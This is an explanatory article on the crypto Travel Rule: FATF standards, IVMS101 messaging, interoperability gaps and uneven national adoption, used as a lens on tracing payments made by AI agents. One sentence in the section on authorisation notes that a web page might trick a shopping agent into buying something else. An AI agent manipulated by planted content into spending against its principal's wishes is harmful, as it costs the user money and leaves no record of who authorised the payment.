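# What the crypto Travel Rule shows about tracing payments made by AI agents

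## What are the Travel Rule and AI agent payments?

The Travel Rule requires a financial firm to pass on identifying information about the payer and the payee when it sends a transfer to another financial firm. It began as a US regulation in the 1990s, and since 2019 the international standard against money laundering has applied it to firms that handle crypto. An AI agent payment is a payment that software built on an AI model starts on somebody's behalf. Such payments again raise the question of who is behind a transfer. The extension of the Travel Rule to crypto is a recent large attempt to answer that question for a payment technology that works without names.

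### Why banks pass on names

A bank transfer often goes through several institutions. Suppose a customer of a small bank in Ohio sends $10,000 to a supplier in Texas. The Ohio bank may hand the order to a larger bank, which pays the supplier's bank. The Ohio bank and the supplier's bank each know their own customer. The bank in the middle knows neither, and sees only one bank paying another unless the Ohio bank includes the customers' names in the payment message.

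US investigators repeatedly ran into this gap. *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations Relating to Orders for Transmittals* (1995), the regulation that created the Travel Rule, describes payment orders that left out the names of sender and recipient, and others where the names never reached the banks in between. The regulation came from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that administers the Bank Secrecy Act, the country's main anti-money-laundering law. Congress had given the Treasury the necessary powers in 1992. On the same day as the Travel Rule, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve Board issued a companion recordkeeping rule, which requires firms to collect and keep the information. A later proposal by the two agencies in the Federal Register (2020) explains that the Travel Rule then requires firms to pass this information along the payment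 chain.

FinCEN's *Funds "Travel" Regulations* (1997), a set of questions and answers for the industry, lists the information that must travel with a transfer. The sender's institution must include the sender's name, address and account number (if the sender used an account), its own identity, the amount, the date and the identity of the recipient's institution. It must include the recipient's name, address and account number only if it has received them. An intermediary must forward everything it receives but has no general duty to obtain missing information. Firms must use the customer's true name, not a code name. They don't automatically send any of this information to the government, but they keep the records for five years so that investigators who request them can quickly find out who sent and received the money.

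The rule covers only transfers of $3,000 or more. FinCEN first proposed a rule with no threshold, but firms outside banking objected to the cost. One reported that 98% of its two million yearly transfers were below $3,000. In response, the Treasury adopted the threshold but encouraged firms to report customers who split their payments to stay under it.

The other difficulty was that Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's own transfer system, did not have enough space in its message fields for full names and addresses, although the competing CHIPS and S.W.I.F.T. systems did. One commenter called the rule unworkable until the format was expanded. The authorities moved the start date from January to May 1996, and FinCEN added a "safe harbor" for transfers before 1998, under which institutions complied as long as they helped one another reconstruct the missing details by hand when the authorities formally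 asked. Expanding the message format still took until the end of 1997, even though this was about as easy a case as a rule of this kind could have, with one country's law and a central bank running the network.

### From US banks to crypto firms

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It cannot legislate, so each country has to write the standards into its own law. FATF's Recommendation 16 contains the international version of the Travel Rule. An earlier text, in *Recommendation 16* from FATF's Caribbean counterpart, CFATF, was titled "Wire transfers" and aimed to deny terrorists and other criminals unrestricted access to such transfers. Under that text, countries were also to make financial institutions watch for transfers that lacked the required details of the originator (the sender)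 or the beneficiary (the intended recipient).

FATF rewrote Recommendation 16 in June 2025, with the changes to take effect by the end of 2030. Under the revision, as described in FATF (2025), a cross-border payment above 1,000 dollars or euros from one person to another should carry a standard set of details: name, address and date of birth. Two other parts of the standard matter for software that shops. Card purchases of goods and services remain exempt from the full requirements, and the payment chain starts with the institution that receives the customer's instruction, so the standard does not cover anything that happened before then.

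FATF (2026) dates the inclusion of crypto in its standards from two decisions. In October 2018, FATF amended Recommendation 15 and added definitions of "virtual asset" and "virtual asset service provider" to its glossary. The list of amendments in FATF (2012), the text of the Recommendations, describes these changes as a clarification of how the anti-money-laundering requirements apply. A virtual asset service provider, or crypto firm, is a business that exchanges, transfers or holds crypto for customers. In June 2019, FATF adopted an interpretive note to Recommendation 15 that sets out these firms' duties, including the Travel Rule.

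Under the Travel Rule, a crypto firm sending a customer's funds to another crypto firm must obtain details of the sender and recipient and pass them on, much as a bank would. The details go through a separate channel because the crypto transfer has no place for them. In the United States, the Federal Reserve Board and FinCEN proposed in 2020 to revise the definition of "money" in their rules to clearly include crypto, and to lower the threshold to $250 for transfers that begin or end abroad.

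### Addresses, wallets and stablecoins

A blockchain is a ledger of transfers that many computers share and keep in agreement, without a bank in charge. On a public blockchain, anyone can read every entry. Each entry shows the amount moved, the time, and the sending and receiving addresses. An address is a string of characters that works rather like an account number, except that no institution has to open it and no name is attached to it. Whoever has an address's secret key can sign transfers from it. In effect, every user goes by a code name, which FinCEN's 1997 guidance forbade bank customers from doing.

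People keep their keys in wallets. With a hosted wallet, a crypto firm holds the customer's keys and knows (or should know) who the customer is. With an unhosted wallet, only the user holds the keys. FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) gives the example of a peer-to-peer transaction in which two users transfer funds between unhosted wallets, acting for themselves and without a crypto firm or other regulated business. FATF's standards do not explicitly subject such transfers to controls, because they generally place duties on intermediaries rather than individuals, with sanctions law as the main exception. Companies that only make hardware wallets or supply unhosted ones also fall outside the standards, unless they carry out exchanges or transfers for their users as a business.

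The Travel Rule works as intended when there is a crypto firm at each end of a transfer. If a customer withdraws funds from an exchange to an unhosted wallet, the exchange knows its customer but has no firm at the other end to send the customer's information to. The rule does not apply to a transfer between two unhosted wallets, because no firm is involved.

A stablecoin is a crypto token meant to hold the value of a currency, usually the US dollar, which makes it far more practical for buying things than a token whose price swings. In the common type, the issuer creates one token for each dollar it takes in and later buys the tokens back. Customers who deal directly with the issuer typically go through identity checks, but people who get the tokens from somebody else and keep them in unhosted wallets may not. The issuer can still see every transfer of its token on a public blockchain, and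 FATF notes that it can program the token to block an address or freeze its holdings. So even when a stablecoin payment goes between two unhosted wallets, there is often a company that may be able to stop the money without knowing whose it is.

### Agents, principals and an ordinary purchase

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, describes systems that interpret a user's objective, plan several steps and deal with digital services. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. An agent payment is a payment that an AI agent starts, whether or not a person approves it.

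That definition is deliberately wide. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (Munday, 2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, relays a list of uses from the card network Visa. An agent may recommend a product without paying for it, start a payment that the user then verifies, such as a one-off bill, or transact by itself under rules the user has set beforehand. The last two are both agent payments, though they leave very different evidence of what the user wanted.

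A freelance researcher, for example, needs rainfall records for a report. She tells her agent to find a suitable dataset and spend no more than $20. The agent compares sellers, chooses one that charges $4, pays in a stablecoin from a wallet she has set up for it, and downloads the file. Protocols such as x402 let software make such payments inside an ordinary web request. The researcher is the principal, and she never sees the seller's name. If she were an employee using an agent for her job, the principal would more likely be her employer.

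Published views largely agree on who is legally responsible for a purchase made by an AI agent. Munday writes that an agent always needs a human to deploy it and that the deployer remains legally responsible for what it does. GLEIF (2026), a paper from the foundation that oversees a global system of identification codes for companies, likewise finds no fundamental challenge to existing legal principles, and says the open questions are how to authorise, control and supervise the software. But the deployer's responsibility helps an investigator only if they can find the deployer.

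### What "traceable" can mean

Suppose the seller turns out to have stolen the rainfall data, or the same address has also been paying for stolen passwords, and somebody wants to trace the $4. That could mean finding out which account paid, who controls that account, who authorised the payment, or what it was for. People tend to treat these four questions as one, but the available records help answer some of them much more than others.

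| Question | What the public blockchain record shows | What a Travel Rule message adds, where a firm must send one |
|---|---|---|
| Which account paid? | The paying address, with the amount, the time and the receiving address | The account details that the sending firm holds |
| Who controls that account? | No name | The name and other details of the firm's customer |
| Who authorised the payment? | Only that the signer had the key | Nothing beyond the customer's identity |
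| What was it for? | Normally nothing | No required entry |

The blockchain record shows only **which account paid**, and it does so reliably because nobody can quietly alter the entry afterwards. But if a crypto firm pools its customers' funds, the address on the ledger belongs to the firm, and only the firm's books show which customer paid.

FinCEN wrote the Travel Rule to establish **who controls the account**, and FATF wanted the same information from crypto firms. Investigators can sometimes infer this from a blockchain by linking addresses to one another and to known businesses, but the ledger itself contains no names. With agents, it is also harder to define what control means. The researcher may hold the key, the company that runs the agent may hold it for her, or the agent may sign by itself with a key stored on a rented server. The party that holds the key can be different from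 the one that should answer for the payment.

**Who authorised the payment** was hardly a separate question for the Travel Rule, because a bank assumes that an order from its customer is the customer's own. Most payment regimes expect to trace an order back to an instruction from the account holder or a legally recognised agent, according to Fintech News Singapore's account of the IMF note. The researcher gave her AI agent a task and a limit, but didn't tell it to pay this seller $4. Whether the purchase fell within that task and limit depends on what she typed, how the agent interpreted it, and perhaps whether a web page tricked the agent into buying something else. None of this is recorded on the blockchain, and knowing the customer's name wouldn't reveal it.

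**What the payment was for** matters most when the purchase itself is the misuse. The ledger shows the same $4 transfer whether it paid for rainfall records or passwords, and the details FinCEN required in 1997 do not include a payment's purpose. Evidence of the purpose would have to come from the seller or the agent's logs.

Davidovic and Tourpe similarly divide agent payments into layers of intent, authorisation and settlement, which correspond roughly to the purpose of the payment, the authority for it and the movement between accounts. Their layers don't cover who controls the account. Anti-money-laundering law has focused most on that question, which is a good reason to keep it separate from authorisation, since an agent can act for a properly identified customer and still make a payment the customer never wanted.

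### Why compare them

Crypto is a useful comparison because regulators faced much the same problem with it in 2019 as they may face with agents. A new way of paying worked across borders from the outset but did not carry the information that the authorities relied on. Regulators could not sensibly place duties on every user, so they placed them on the businesses in the middle and expected those businesses to build the means of complying. Proposals that wallet providers, payment companies or the firms that run agents should identify the parties to agent payments take a similar approach, and the crypto rollout offers several years of experience with how it works in practice.

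The Travel Rule is still only an analogy for agent payments, and the researcher's $4 dataset shows where it might fail. The purchase is well below the US threshold. If her agent pays from an unhosted wallet, no sending firm is involved to write a message, and if it pays by card, the exemption for goods and services removes most of the requirements. Even a fully compliant message would include her name but not show whether she had authorised the purchase. The Travel Rule developed around transfers between two customers of two identified institutions, each of whom had told their institution what to do. Agent payments may differ in all these respects, and lessons from crypto exchanges apply only to the extent that the differences don't matter.

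## How do crypto firms exchange the data, and why did their systems fail to connect?

In a bank transfer, the payment order is a message between banks, so it can carry the customer's name. Crypto firms send the tokens over the blockchain but send the names to each other over a separate, private connection, because a name written to a public blockchain would stay there for anyone to read.

FATF accepts this arrangement. AMLBot's *FATF Crypto Travel Rule Explained* quotes FATF's standards, which let firms send the information "directly or indirectly" and don't require them to attach it to the transfer. The guide also quotes FATF's *Updated Guidance for a Risk-Based Approach to Virtual Assets* (2021), which requires firms to send the information before or with the tokens. Firms have struggled to coordinate the data with the transfers, and often had no private connection for sending it.

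### One transfer, step by step

Suppose Maria, a customer of exchange A, wants to send $5,000 in stablecoins to Daniel, a customer of exchange B. The amount is above the US threshold for the Travel Rule, and in the EU the rule applies to transfers of any size between crypto firms, according to FinIntegrity. Daniel copies a deposit address from B's app and texts it to Maria, who pastes it into A's withdrawal form.

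A first collects the details. It has had Maria's name and identity documents since she opened her account, but all it knows about Daniel is what she types. FATF allows for this by requiring A to hold "required and accurate" information about the sender but only "required" information about the recipient. If Maria picks the wrong exchange from a list, every later step relies on that mistake.

Next, A has to work out whether the address belongs to a firm and, if so, which one. If it wrongly concludes that Daniel holds his own keys, it sends no message, and B receives $5,000 with no name. If it picks the wrong firm, Maria's personal details go to a company not involved in the payment.

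After A correctly identifies B, it still has to decide whether to trust B with a customer's identity, so it checks whether B has a licence, screens B against sanctions lists and judges whether B can keep the data safe. According to the glossary of Notabene, a vendor of Travel Rule software, FATF requires checks on the other firm whichever type of network the two use. One exchange brand may consist of several companies in different countries, so A may recognise the brand without knowing which company holds Daniel's account.

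A then sends the message. Besides the two identities, it must describe the transfer (token, blockchain, amount and address) in enough detail for B to recognise the deposit. If A and B use incompatible systems, the process stops here, because A cannot deliver the message even if it is complete and B is trustworthy.

When the message does arrive, B looks up the address in its records, compares Daniel's name with the name on the account and screens Maria against sanctions lists. Then it accepts the transfer, rejects it or asks for more information. Strict name matching rejects "Dan Okafor" when the account belongs to Daniel Chukwuemeka Okafor, but loose matching lets through strangers with similar names. The blockchain transfer takes seconds or minutes, but if B passes a doubtful match to an employee, A may have to wait until the next working day for an answer.

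Once B has accepted, A signs the transfer and broadcasts it to the blockchain. A also sends B the transaction ID, the unique code of the ledger entry, so that B can match the deposit to the message and credit Daniel. Mistakes are hard to undo after this point because B cannot refuse tokens that arrive at its address and can return them only by making a new transfer. If A paid from a pooled wallet, tokens sent back to the paying address reach A with nothing to show that they are Maria's. The blockchain analytics company TRM Labs lists returning funds after incomplete messages among the practical obstacles to the rule.

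Finally, both firms store the message, the reply and the transaction ID. An investigator needs the message to learn the names behind a ledger entry, and the transaction ID to find the entry that shows the money moved. The *Tax Policy Handbook for Crypto Assets* (2024) lists recordkeeping and the retrieval of old messages among the shortcomings of some commercial tools.

The blockchain doesn't enforce this order of events. A can broadcast the transfer and send the names an hour later, or never, and Daniel's tokens will still arrive. Late messages were a common fault of the tools that firms bought. According to 21 Analytics' *2024 FATF Targeted Update Summarised with Recommendations*, such delays undermined sanctions screening and the checks on the other firm. If the names come an hour late, B already has the money by the time it can check whether the sender is under sanctions.

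The handbook mentions a related fault, in which some tools send transaction IDs instead of wallet addresses. A transaction ID does not exist until A has put together the transfer, so a message that relies on one tends to arrive when the payment is already under way. With the address, B could have checked the account beforehand.

### What the message contains

*Gateways for Institutional-Grade Commerce and Interoperability of Digital Assets* (2025) lists the core of the message as a name and an account number for both the sender and the recipient. Regul8's *FATF Travel Rule*, an unsigned guide for people building compliance software, adds one more identifier for the sender, which can take several forms.

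| Entry | In Maria's transfer | Which firm can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's name | Her legal name | A, from her identity documents |
| Sender's account | Her account number or wallet address at A | A |
| A further identifier for the sender | Her address, national identity number, customer number, or date and place of birth | A |
| Recipient's name | Daniel's name as she typed it | B, from its own customer records |
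| Recipient's account | The deposit address | B |

Neither firm can confirm the whole message alone, which is why B's reply matters as much as A's message.

Within a year after FATF extended the rule to crypto, a working group of industry associations wrote a common format for these entries, the interVASP Messaging Standard, or IVMS101. Each field has a fixed name and, where possible, a fixed set of codes. The format has sections for the sender, the recipient, their two firms and any firms in between. For a person, it separates the family name from other names and marks each name as legal, birth or alias. It can also include the name in its local script, so a Korean exchange can compare a name in Korean letters with its own records without guessing at a transliteration.

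Regul8 writes that virtually every vendor supports IVMS101, and firms have come closer to agreement on it than on any other part of the system. But the format covers only the identities. It provides no means of finding B, verifying B's identity, or encrypting and delivering the message. The software vendor InvestGlass likewise advises firms to keep the data standard separate from the transport channel, and to test acknowledgements and errors separately. IVMS101 also leaves out the token and the amount, which each messaging protocol adds in its own way. Two firms that both use IVMS101 correctly can therefore still lack an agreed way to send the data or dispute its contents.

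### Finding the firm behind an address

A US bank account comes with a routing number that identifies the bank, but a blockchain address has no equivalent. An address at a large exchange looks the same as one that a person controls from their own phone. 21 Analytics, which sells Travel Rule software, calls this problem "discoverability". Its *VASP chain for FATF Travel Rule* ranks discoverability as the biggest challenge that the rule created.

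The easiest solution is to ask Maria. But she may not know where Daniel keeps his account, or she may claim that the address is her own wallet because she expects fewer questions. In the EU, however, a firm must check that a customer controls a self-hosted wallet when she transfers more than €1,000 to or from it.

A can also consult blockchain analytics, which link addresses to known businesses by their past behaviour. Exchanges commonly give each customer a separate deposit address and later sweep the deposits into a main wallet, which shows that the address belongs to the exchange. If Daniel has just opened his account, his address has no past transactions to analyse. The analytics will identify it quite reliably a day later, but by then A no longer needs the information.

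A can also ask the other firms in a members-only network whether the address is theirs. If one says yes, A has found Daniel's exchange. If none replies, Daniel may use an unhosted wallet, his exchange may belong to a different network, or its system may be down, and A has different duties in each case.

The Travel Rule Protocol (TRP), which the OpenVASP Association maintains, avoids this problem by having the recipient tell the sender where the message should go. B gives Daniel a "Travel Address", a string that encodes the web location where B receives Travel Rule messages. Daniel passes this string to Maria in place of a bare blockchain address. A decodes it, sends the message to that location and, if B accepts, gets back the blockchain address to pay. This also prevents A from paying too early, because A doesn't have the blockchain address until B accepts. But the protocol works only if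 both exchanges support it and Daniel uses the new string. If he texts Maria an ordinary address out of habit, A again has to guess where to send the message.

A universal directory that matched every address to a firm would solve the problem more directly, but no such directory exists. Exchanges create new addresses all the time, so it would need constant updating. Anyone with access could also see which flows on the public ledger belong to which exchange, and few businesses would want their competitors to know that. Vendors and networks keep directories of firms, with licences and contact points. These help once A has identified B, but A cannot use them alone to find out who holds an address.

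Firms can't get a complete list of crypto businesses while governments don't have one. At least 34 jurisdictions had no public list of their licensed or registered crypto firms, according to 21 Analytics' summary of FATF's 2024 update. In July 2026, FATF reported that countries still struggled to identify who was running crypto businesses, and that 76 of 130 countries had licensed or registered one. It also urged firms to look for accounts that offshore exchanges open while posing as ordinary retail customers. When an exchange does this, A finds the right firm, B finds a matching name, and the message is complete, but the actual recipient is a customer of the exchange, which neither A nor B has noticed.

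### Why the networks did not connect

FATF set the requirement and left the technology to the industry. Crypto had no central network that every firm already used, like the one the Federal Reserve runs for banks, and countries wrote their own laws at different times. Firms therefore bought or built whatever would satisfy their own regulator first. These systems included open protocols, members-only networks and commercial services, many of which could not exchange messages with one another.

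TRISA, the Travel Rule Information Sharing Alliance, is an open network that vets each firm that applies, issues it a digital certificate and lists it in a directory. Members then send encrypted messages directly to each other and check each other's certificates, much as a browser checks that a website is genuine. TRP uses ordinary web requests and has no central membership, so each firm decides for itself whom to trust. A TRISA member and a TRP user may both fill in IVMS101 correctly, but their systems use different methods to find the other firm, prove identity and package the message.

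Only members can use a closed network. Coinbase and other US exchanges launched one, TRUST, in 2022. In South Korea, rival groups of exchanges built two, CODE and VerifyVASP. These were not yet connected when the rule took effect there in March 2022, even though all the exchanges were subject to the same regulator and law. The groups linked the systems some weeks later.

A good argument for a closed network is that its operator can vet every firm and bind them all to one contract on how to handle personal data. This makes it easier for A to send Maria's details to a firm it has never dealt with. The drawback is for transfers between members and firms outside the network. Notabene's *4 Key Findings from the FATF's Targeted Update on Implementation* reports that FATF has stressed since 2022 that the rule needs solutions that work together globally. Notabene sells a service of that sort, so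 it has a commercial interest in this point.

According to the same Notabene article, firms adopt the tools largely because their trading partners already have to comply and they want to keep transacting with them. If so, a firm will tend to choose whatever its main partners use, and the market will settle into clusters of firms using the same tool. Each cluster works well for the firms inside it, so they have no strong reason to switch.

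*Design of Blockchain-based Travel Rule Compliance System* (2022) proposes that firms authenticate one another and exchange the data peer to peer, with the help of a blockchain. No third party would handle the messages, so firms would not need to trust a network operator, and they would expose no more data than necessary. The design would not make the existing networks compatible, though, and until every firm adopted it, it would be one more system to connect.

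### The arithmetic of connecting them

If each of n separate networks builds a direct link to every other, each needs n − 1 links. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every link twice, once from each end, so the total is n(n − 1)/2.

| Number of networks | Links if every pair connects directly | Connections if all join one hub |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 |
| 20 | 190 | 20 |

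A hub saves no work when there are only three networks, but with 20, linking every pair directly takes almost ten times as much work as linking each network to a hub. A newcomer would then have to build 20 more direct links. A shared standard has the same advantage as a hub, because each network implements it once and can then reach all the others.

Counting pairs of exchanges makes the effect on customers easier to see. If 100 exchanges are divided evenly among five closed networks, each network of 20 contains 190 pairs. Together, the networks cover 950 of the 4,950 possible pairs, or 19%. The other 81% cannot exchange messages, even though every exchange has bought a Travel Rule tool. Linking two of the networks adds 400 pairs and raises coverage to about 27%. Reaching 100% takes ten links, so that every network is connected to every other.

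Coverage also lags behind adoption when there is only one network. If 60 of the 100 exchanges join it, they form 1,770 pairs, about 36% of all possible pairs. These figures weight all exchanges equally, but a few large ones handle much of the traffic. If those share a network, it covers a much larger share of transfers than of pairs. Customers of small exchanges would be served worst, especially in countries where a different network is popular.

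A firm can join several networks instead of waiting for them to connect to each other. If all 100 exchanges joined all five networks, they would need 500 memberships, each with its own fees, software and staff training. A large exchange can afford five memberships, but it may make more sense for a small one to restrict whom its customers can pay.

A hub's operator may see who pays whom and can raise its prices, and if the hub goes offline, all data exchange through it stops. A shared standard avoids relying on a single operator but needs the big networks to cooperate. They have the least to gain from linking, because firms join them to reach members they can't reach any other way. Smaller networks gain the most from links but have the least power to insist on them.

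The formula also treats every link as the same amount of work. IVMS101 makes names and addresses easier to translate, but a link must also handle everything the format leaves out. The two networks must agree on whether each will accept firms the other has vetted. They also need a way to search for an address across both networks and a shared understanding of replies, so that "no such customer" isn't read as "still checking". If a link delivers the names but loses a rejection, A may go ahead with a payment that B meant to refuse.

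### Differences in national law

Better software cannot remove every obstacle, because the messages have to satisfy different countries' laws. FATF's standard requires the recipient's name, but the US rule doesn't if the sender's firm lacks it. A message that is lawful when it leaves New York can therefore be incomplete when it reaches another country. FATF also allows a choice between the sender's address and the sender's date and place of birth, so one country may require an item that another country's firms do not collect.

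Countries' rules differ on whether a firm has to send a message at all. Japan requires its crypto firms to send the data only if the receiving firm is in a jurisdiction with equivalent rules. The country's financial regulator, the Financial Services Agency (2025), considers a notification of little use where the other side has no legal framework for it. The agency's list of these jurisdictions had 28 entries until it added 30 more from 1 August 2025. Germany was on the original list and France was added in August, so in July 2025 a Tokyo exchange had to send Maria's details to an exchange in Frankfurt but not to one in Paris, although the same EU law applied to both. A messaging system has to keep track of such lists and their dates for every pair of countries it serves.

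FATF's 2025 revision of Recommendation 16 includes a standard set of details, which may reduce the differences in content, but countries have until the end of the decade to apply it.

The Travel Rule can conflict with data protection law. It obliges A to send Maria's name, and perhaps her home address, to another company, possibly in a country with weak privacy law, and EU law restricts such exports of personal data. A fraudster could also set up a sham exchange to collect identities, or break into a real one with poor security. A careful protocol reduces these risks by splitting the exchange into two stages. A first sends only the wallet address, and once B confirms that it holds that address, A sends the names, encrypted so that only B can read them. This requires an extra round of messages, and both firms' systems have to support it. If they don't, A has to choose between sending the names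 without that confirmation and delaying the payment.

Regulators have not accepted these difficulties as an excuse. Notabene's *Key Takeaways from FATF's 2024 Targeted Update* (2024) quotes two examples from FATF. One jurisdiction acknowledged that poor interoperability was hurting its firms but said it would still penalise those that failed to comply. Another imposed orders on a firm whose tool sent data late and did not cover all the tokens the firm handled. This pressure makes firms demand better tools from their vendors, but it can also make them refuse transfers they can't document.

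### What had changed by 2026

There has been progress on the common format, and more firms now have a legal reason to use it. In FATF's 2025 survey, 85 of 117 countries had passed Travel Rule laws, and a year later 91 of 109 had. The proportion rose partly because fewer countries answered, but more laws also mean that more exchanges must reply when A sends a message. The additions to Japan's list are a more concrete sign of progress, because each one made messages required on a route where they had not been.

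In June 2025 FATF also published *Best Practices in Travel Rule Supervision*, a set of examples that countries may consider when designing their own supervision (FATF, 2025). The update published the same day recommended the paper to firms too, for its examples of working groups, training and partnerships between regulators and industry, some of which had led to industry initiatives on compliance. Helping supervisors is a sensible response to the incentive problem, because a regulator can push a whole national market to adopt compatible tools when no single firm would do so alone, but it depends on regulators taking part. Of the countries with Travel Rule laws, 35 had issued findings or taken other supervisory or enforcement action focused on the rule by the 2025 survey, and 36 by the 2026 survey. FATF suggests that many supervisors are still setting up, or are helping firms to fix problems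 informally, so the count may understate the pressure on firms.

The networks had not merged into one system. In *SoK*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined 41 commercial compliance platforms and 28 academic prototypes and concluded that the lack of a universally adopted protocol had left the industry with fragmented solutions. Many of those platforms do other jobs, such as monitoring transactions, and the survey relied heavily on the companies' own documents, so it is better evidence that no common protocol existed than of how well any one product worked. In 2024, the *Tax Policy Handbook* had named interoperability as the most important challenge, and FATF called the "persistent gaps" in implementation a serious concern in the same words in 2025 and 2026.

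It is hard to tell how much better a typical transfer fares, because FATF's surveys record what governments report about their laws and supervision, and neither update gives the share of transfers that arrive with a complete message on time. A country can count as having implemented the rule even if its exchanges cannot reach half of their counterparties. Finance Magnates' *FATF Says 83% Have Crypto Travel Rules, but Action Stays Near 40%*, which covers the 2026 figures, advises firms that have bought a Travel Rule tool to keep testing whether its directory is current, whether it supports the tokens they handle and whether its messages reach other systems.

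## How did uneven adoption weaken the rule?

Two exchanges with compatible software can still fail to share names if only one is legally required to. FATF's standard doesn't bind firms until a country writes it into law, and countries have done this years apart. The industry calls this gap the sunrise problem because the rule, like sunrise, reaches different countries at different times.

### A firm with the rule and a firm without it

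Suppose Maria's exchange, A, is in Singapore and Daniel's exchange, B, is in Buenos Aires. In a table of 69 jurisdictions that FATF (2026) published in July, Singapore has the Travel Rule and Argentina does not. Argentina licenses crypto firms and reports having taken enforcement action against some, so B may be a respectable business. But B has no legal duty to accept Maria's details, compare Daniel's name with its records or answer A's message.

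A still has to satisfy its own regulator, and none of its options is good. It can make the payment without sending the names to B. Japan's rules allow this for payments to countries without an equivalent law. A then has records on both Maria and Daniel, but B has none on Maria. An Argentine investigator who starts from Daniel's account sees a deposit from an unfamiliar address and has to work out that it belongs to A before asking Singapore for the records.

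A could send the names anyway, but B may have no system to receive them. Even if B has one, the Travel Rule does not require it to check or keep the names. A may also find it hard to justify sending personal data abroad to a firm with no legal need for it.

A could also press B to comply voluntarily as a condition of doing business. B would then pay for software and staff that its Argentine competitors do without. B may think this worthwhile if A's customers account for a large share of B's deposits, but if A is small, it lacks that leverage.

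Finally, A can refuse the transfer. This is A's safest choice with its regulator, and FATF gives this caution some support by saying that countries may treat all crypto firms from a jurisdiction that does not effectively license them as higher-risk. But Maria can still pay Daniel by withdrawing the $5,000 to her own wallet and sending it from there, in which case A never learns about Daniel.

Payments in the other direction are harder to handle, because tokens from B arrive even if B sends no names. A can return the deposit, hold it while asking Maria who sent it, or credit it and accept a gap in its records. It can also ask B, but B doesn't have to reply.

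Uneven adoption also gives firms a reason to operate where the rule is not in force. Their customers face fewer questions and probably get their money sooner. FATF reports that some offshore firms incorporate in weakly supervised countries, or route customers' activity through them, to minimise their Travel Rule duties and customer checks. They use the savings to charge lower prices. The competitive position of a firm that must follow the rule therefore depends partly on laws in countries where it has no office.

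### What FATF's surveys counted

FATF asks governments each year whether they have passed a Travel Rule law for crypto firms. The table shows their answers. Each percentage is a share of the countries whose answers FATF counted that year.

| Survey | Law passed | Law in progress | Neither | Countries counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 35 (39%) | 27 | 28 | 90 |
| 2024 | 65 (69%) | 15 | 14 | 94 |
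| 2025 | 85 (73%) | 14 | 18 | 117 |
| 2026 | 91 (83%) | 11 | 7 | 109 |

Four years after FATF adopted the standard, fewer than two in five of these countries had a law implementing it. The number nearly doubled in the following year. Part of that increase probably came from the EU, which adopted one regulation for all its member states in 2023. The regulation did not apply until the end of 2024, so a country could count as having passed the rule well before any firm there had to follow it.

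Adoption is also concentrated. Of the 91 jurisdictions with a law in 2026, 34 were FATF members and another 26 belonged to MONEYVAL, its counterpart for European countries outside FATF. The remaining 31 belonged to the other regional bodies.

The 2026 percentage has several weaknesses, most of which make it look better than it should. FATF does not verify the governments' answers, and it describes some of them as confusing. For example, some countries reported inspecting crypto firms but had never licensed or registered one.

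The group of respondents also changes. If FATF had counted 117 countries in 2026, as it did in 2025, the 91 laws would have amounted to 78%.

FATF did not put its survey's Travel Rule questions to the 16 countries that had not yet decided whether to permit or ban crypto firms. None of them is likely to have a working Travel Rule, and adding them to the 109 would lower the share to about 73%. FATF also leaves out countries that ban crypto firms completely, which makes sense because they have no lawful firms to apply the rule to. But this means a country without a Travel Rule law can raise the global percentage by banning crypto firms instead of regulating them. In 2023, 16 countries had a complete or partial ban. In 2026, 21 had complete bans and another 12 had partial ones.

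The survey was answered by 147 of the 205 jurisdictions in FATF's global network, and FATF assumes that the other 58 have made no progress. The 91 jurisdictions with Travel Rule laws make up 44% of the whole network.

These answers can be checked against the mutual evaluations run by FATF and its regional counterparts, in which assessors from other countries examine whether a country's laws meet the standards. Of the 149 jurisdictions assessed on crypto by April 2026, 13 fully met the criterion that includes the Travel Rule and 30 mostly met it, which together make 29%. Another 45 did not meet it at all. The 29% is not fully comparable with the 83%, because the criterion also covers customer checks and other preventive measures, and some ratings are years old (the one for the United States dates from 2020). Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that many countries have a law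 that falls short of the standard.

### Laws that supervisors have not used

A Travel Rule law may not change what B does if nobody checks compliance. By 2026, 55 of the 91 countries with such a law (60%) had taken no supervisory or enforcement action on it, according to the main text of FATF's report. The report's summary gives the share as "almost half", but the main text is the better guide because it includes the counts.

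A year earlier, the figure was 50 of 85, or 59%. FATF describes the 2026 results as progress, but six more countries had laws and only one more had acted on them.

Inexperience with crypto cannot fully explain this. Of the 95 countries that require crypto firms to hold a licence or register, 77 reported inspecting them, and 67 had taken enforcement or other administrative action against them. Many supervisors were therefore already dealing with crypto firms but had not yet acted on this rule. Some may have cases in progress, as FATF suggests, but the survey doesn't show how many.

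### How many pairs of firms does the law cover?

The Travel Rule needs firms at both ends of a payment to take part, so the share of countries with a law overstates how often the rule works. If a share p of countries has a law, and two firms come independently from countries in the survey, the chance that the law binds both is p². The chance that it binds exactly one is 2p(1 − p). In 2023, p was 35/90, or about 0.39, so the chance that the law bound both firms was about 0.15.

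| Survey | Law binds both firms | Law binds only one | Law binds neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 15% | 48% | 37% |
| 2024 | 48% | 43% | 10% |
| 2025 | 53% | 40% | 7% |
| 2026 | 70% | 28% | 3% |

(Some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding.)

The middle column measures the sunrise problem. It is zero when no country has the rule, reaches a maximum of 50% when half of countries do, and falls to zero when all do. So in the early years of a rollout, each new law creates more mixed pairs than it removes. In 2023 the mixed share was almost at its peak, which helps explain why the firms that complied first had so many counterparties that could not or would not answer. By 2026 the share had fallen to a little over a quarter.

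If only countries that have acted on the rule count, p in 2026 is 36/109, and both firms come from such countries in about 11% of pairs. The 70% figure assumes that every firm obeys the law once it exists, while the 11% figure assumes that firms obey only where a supervisor has already acted. Actual compliance presumably falls between the two, since a firm may comply because it fears a first inspection. Even when the law binds both firms, they still need messaging systems that connect.

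### Why the size of the market matters

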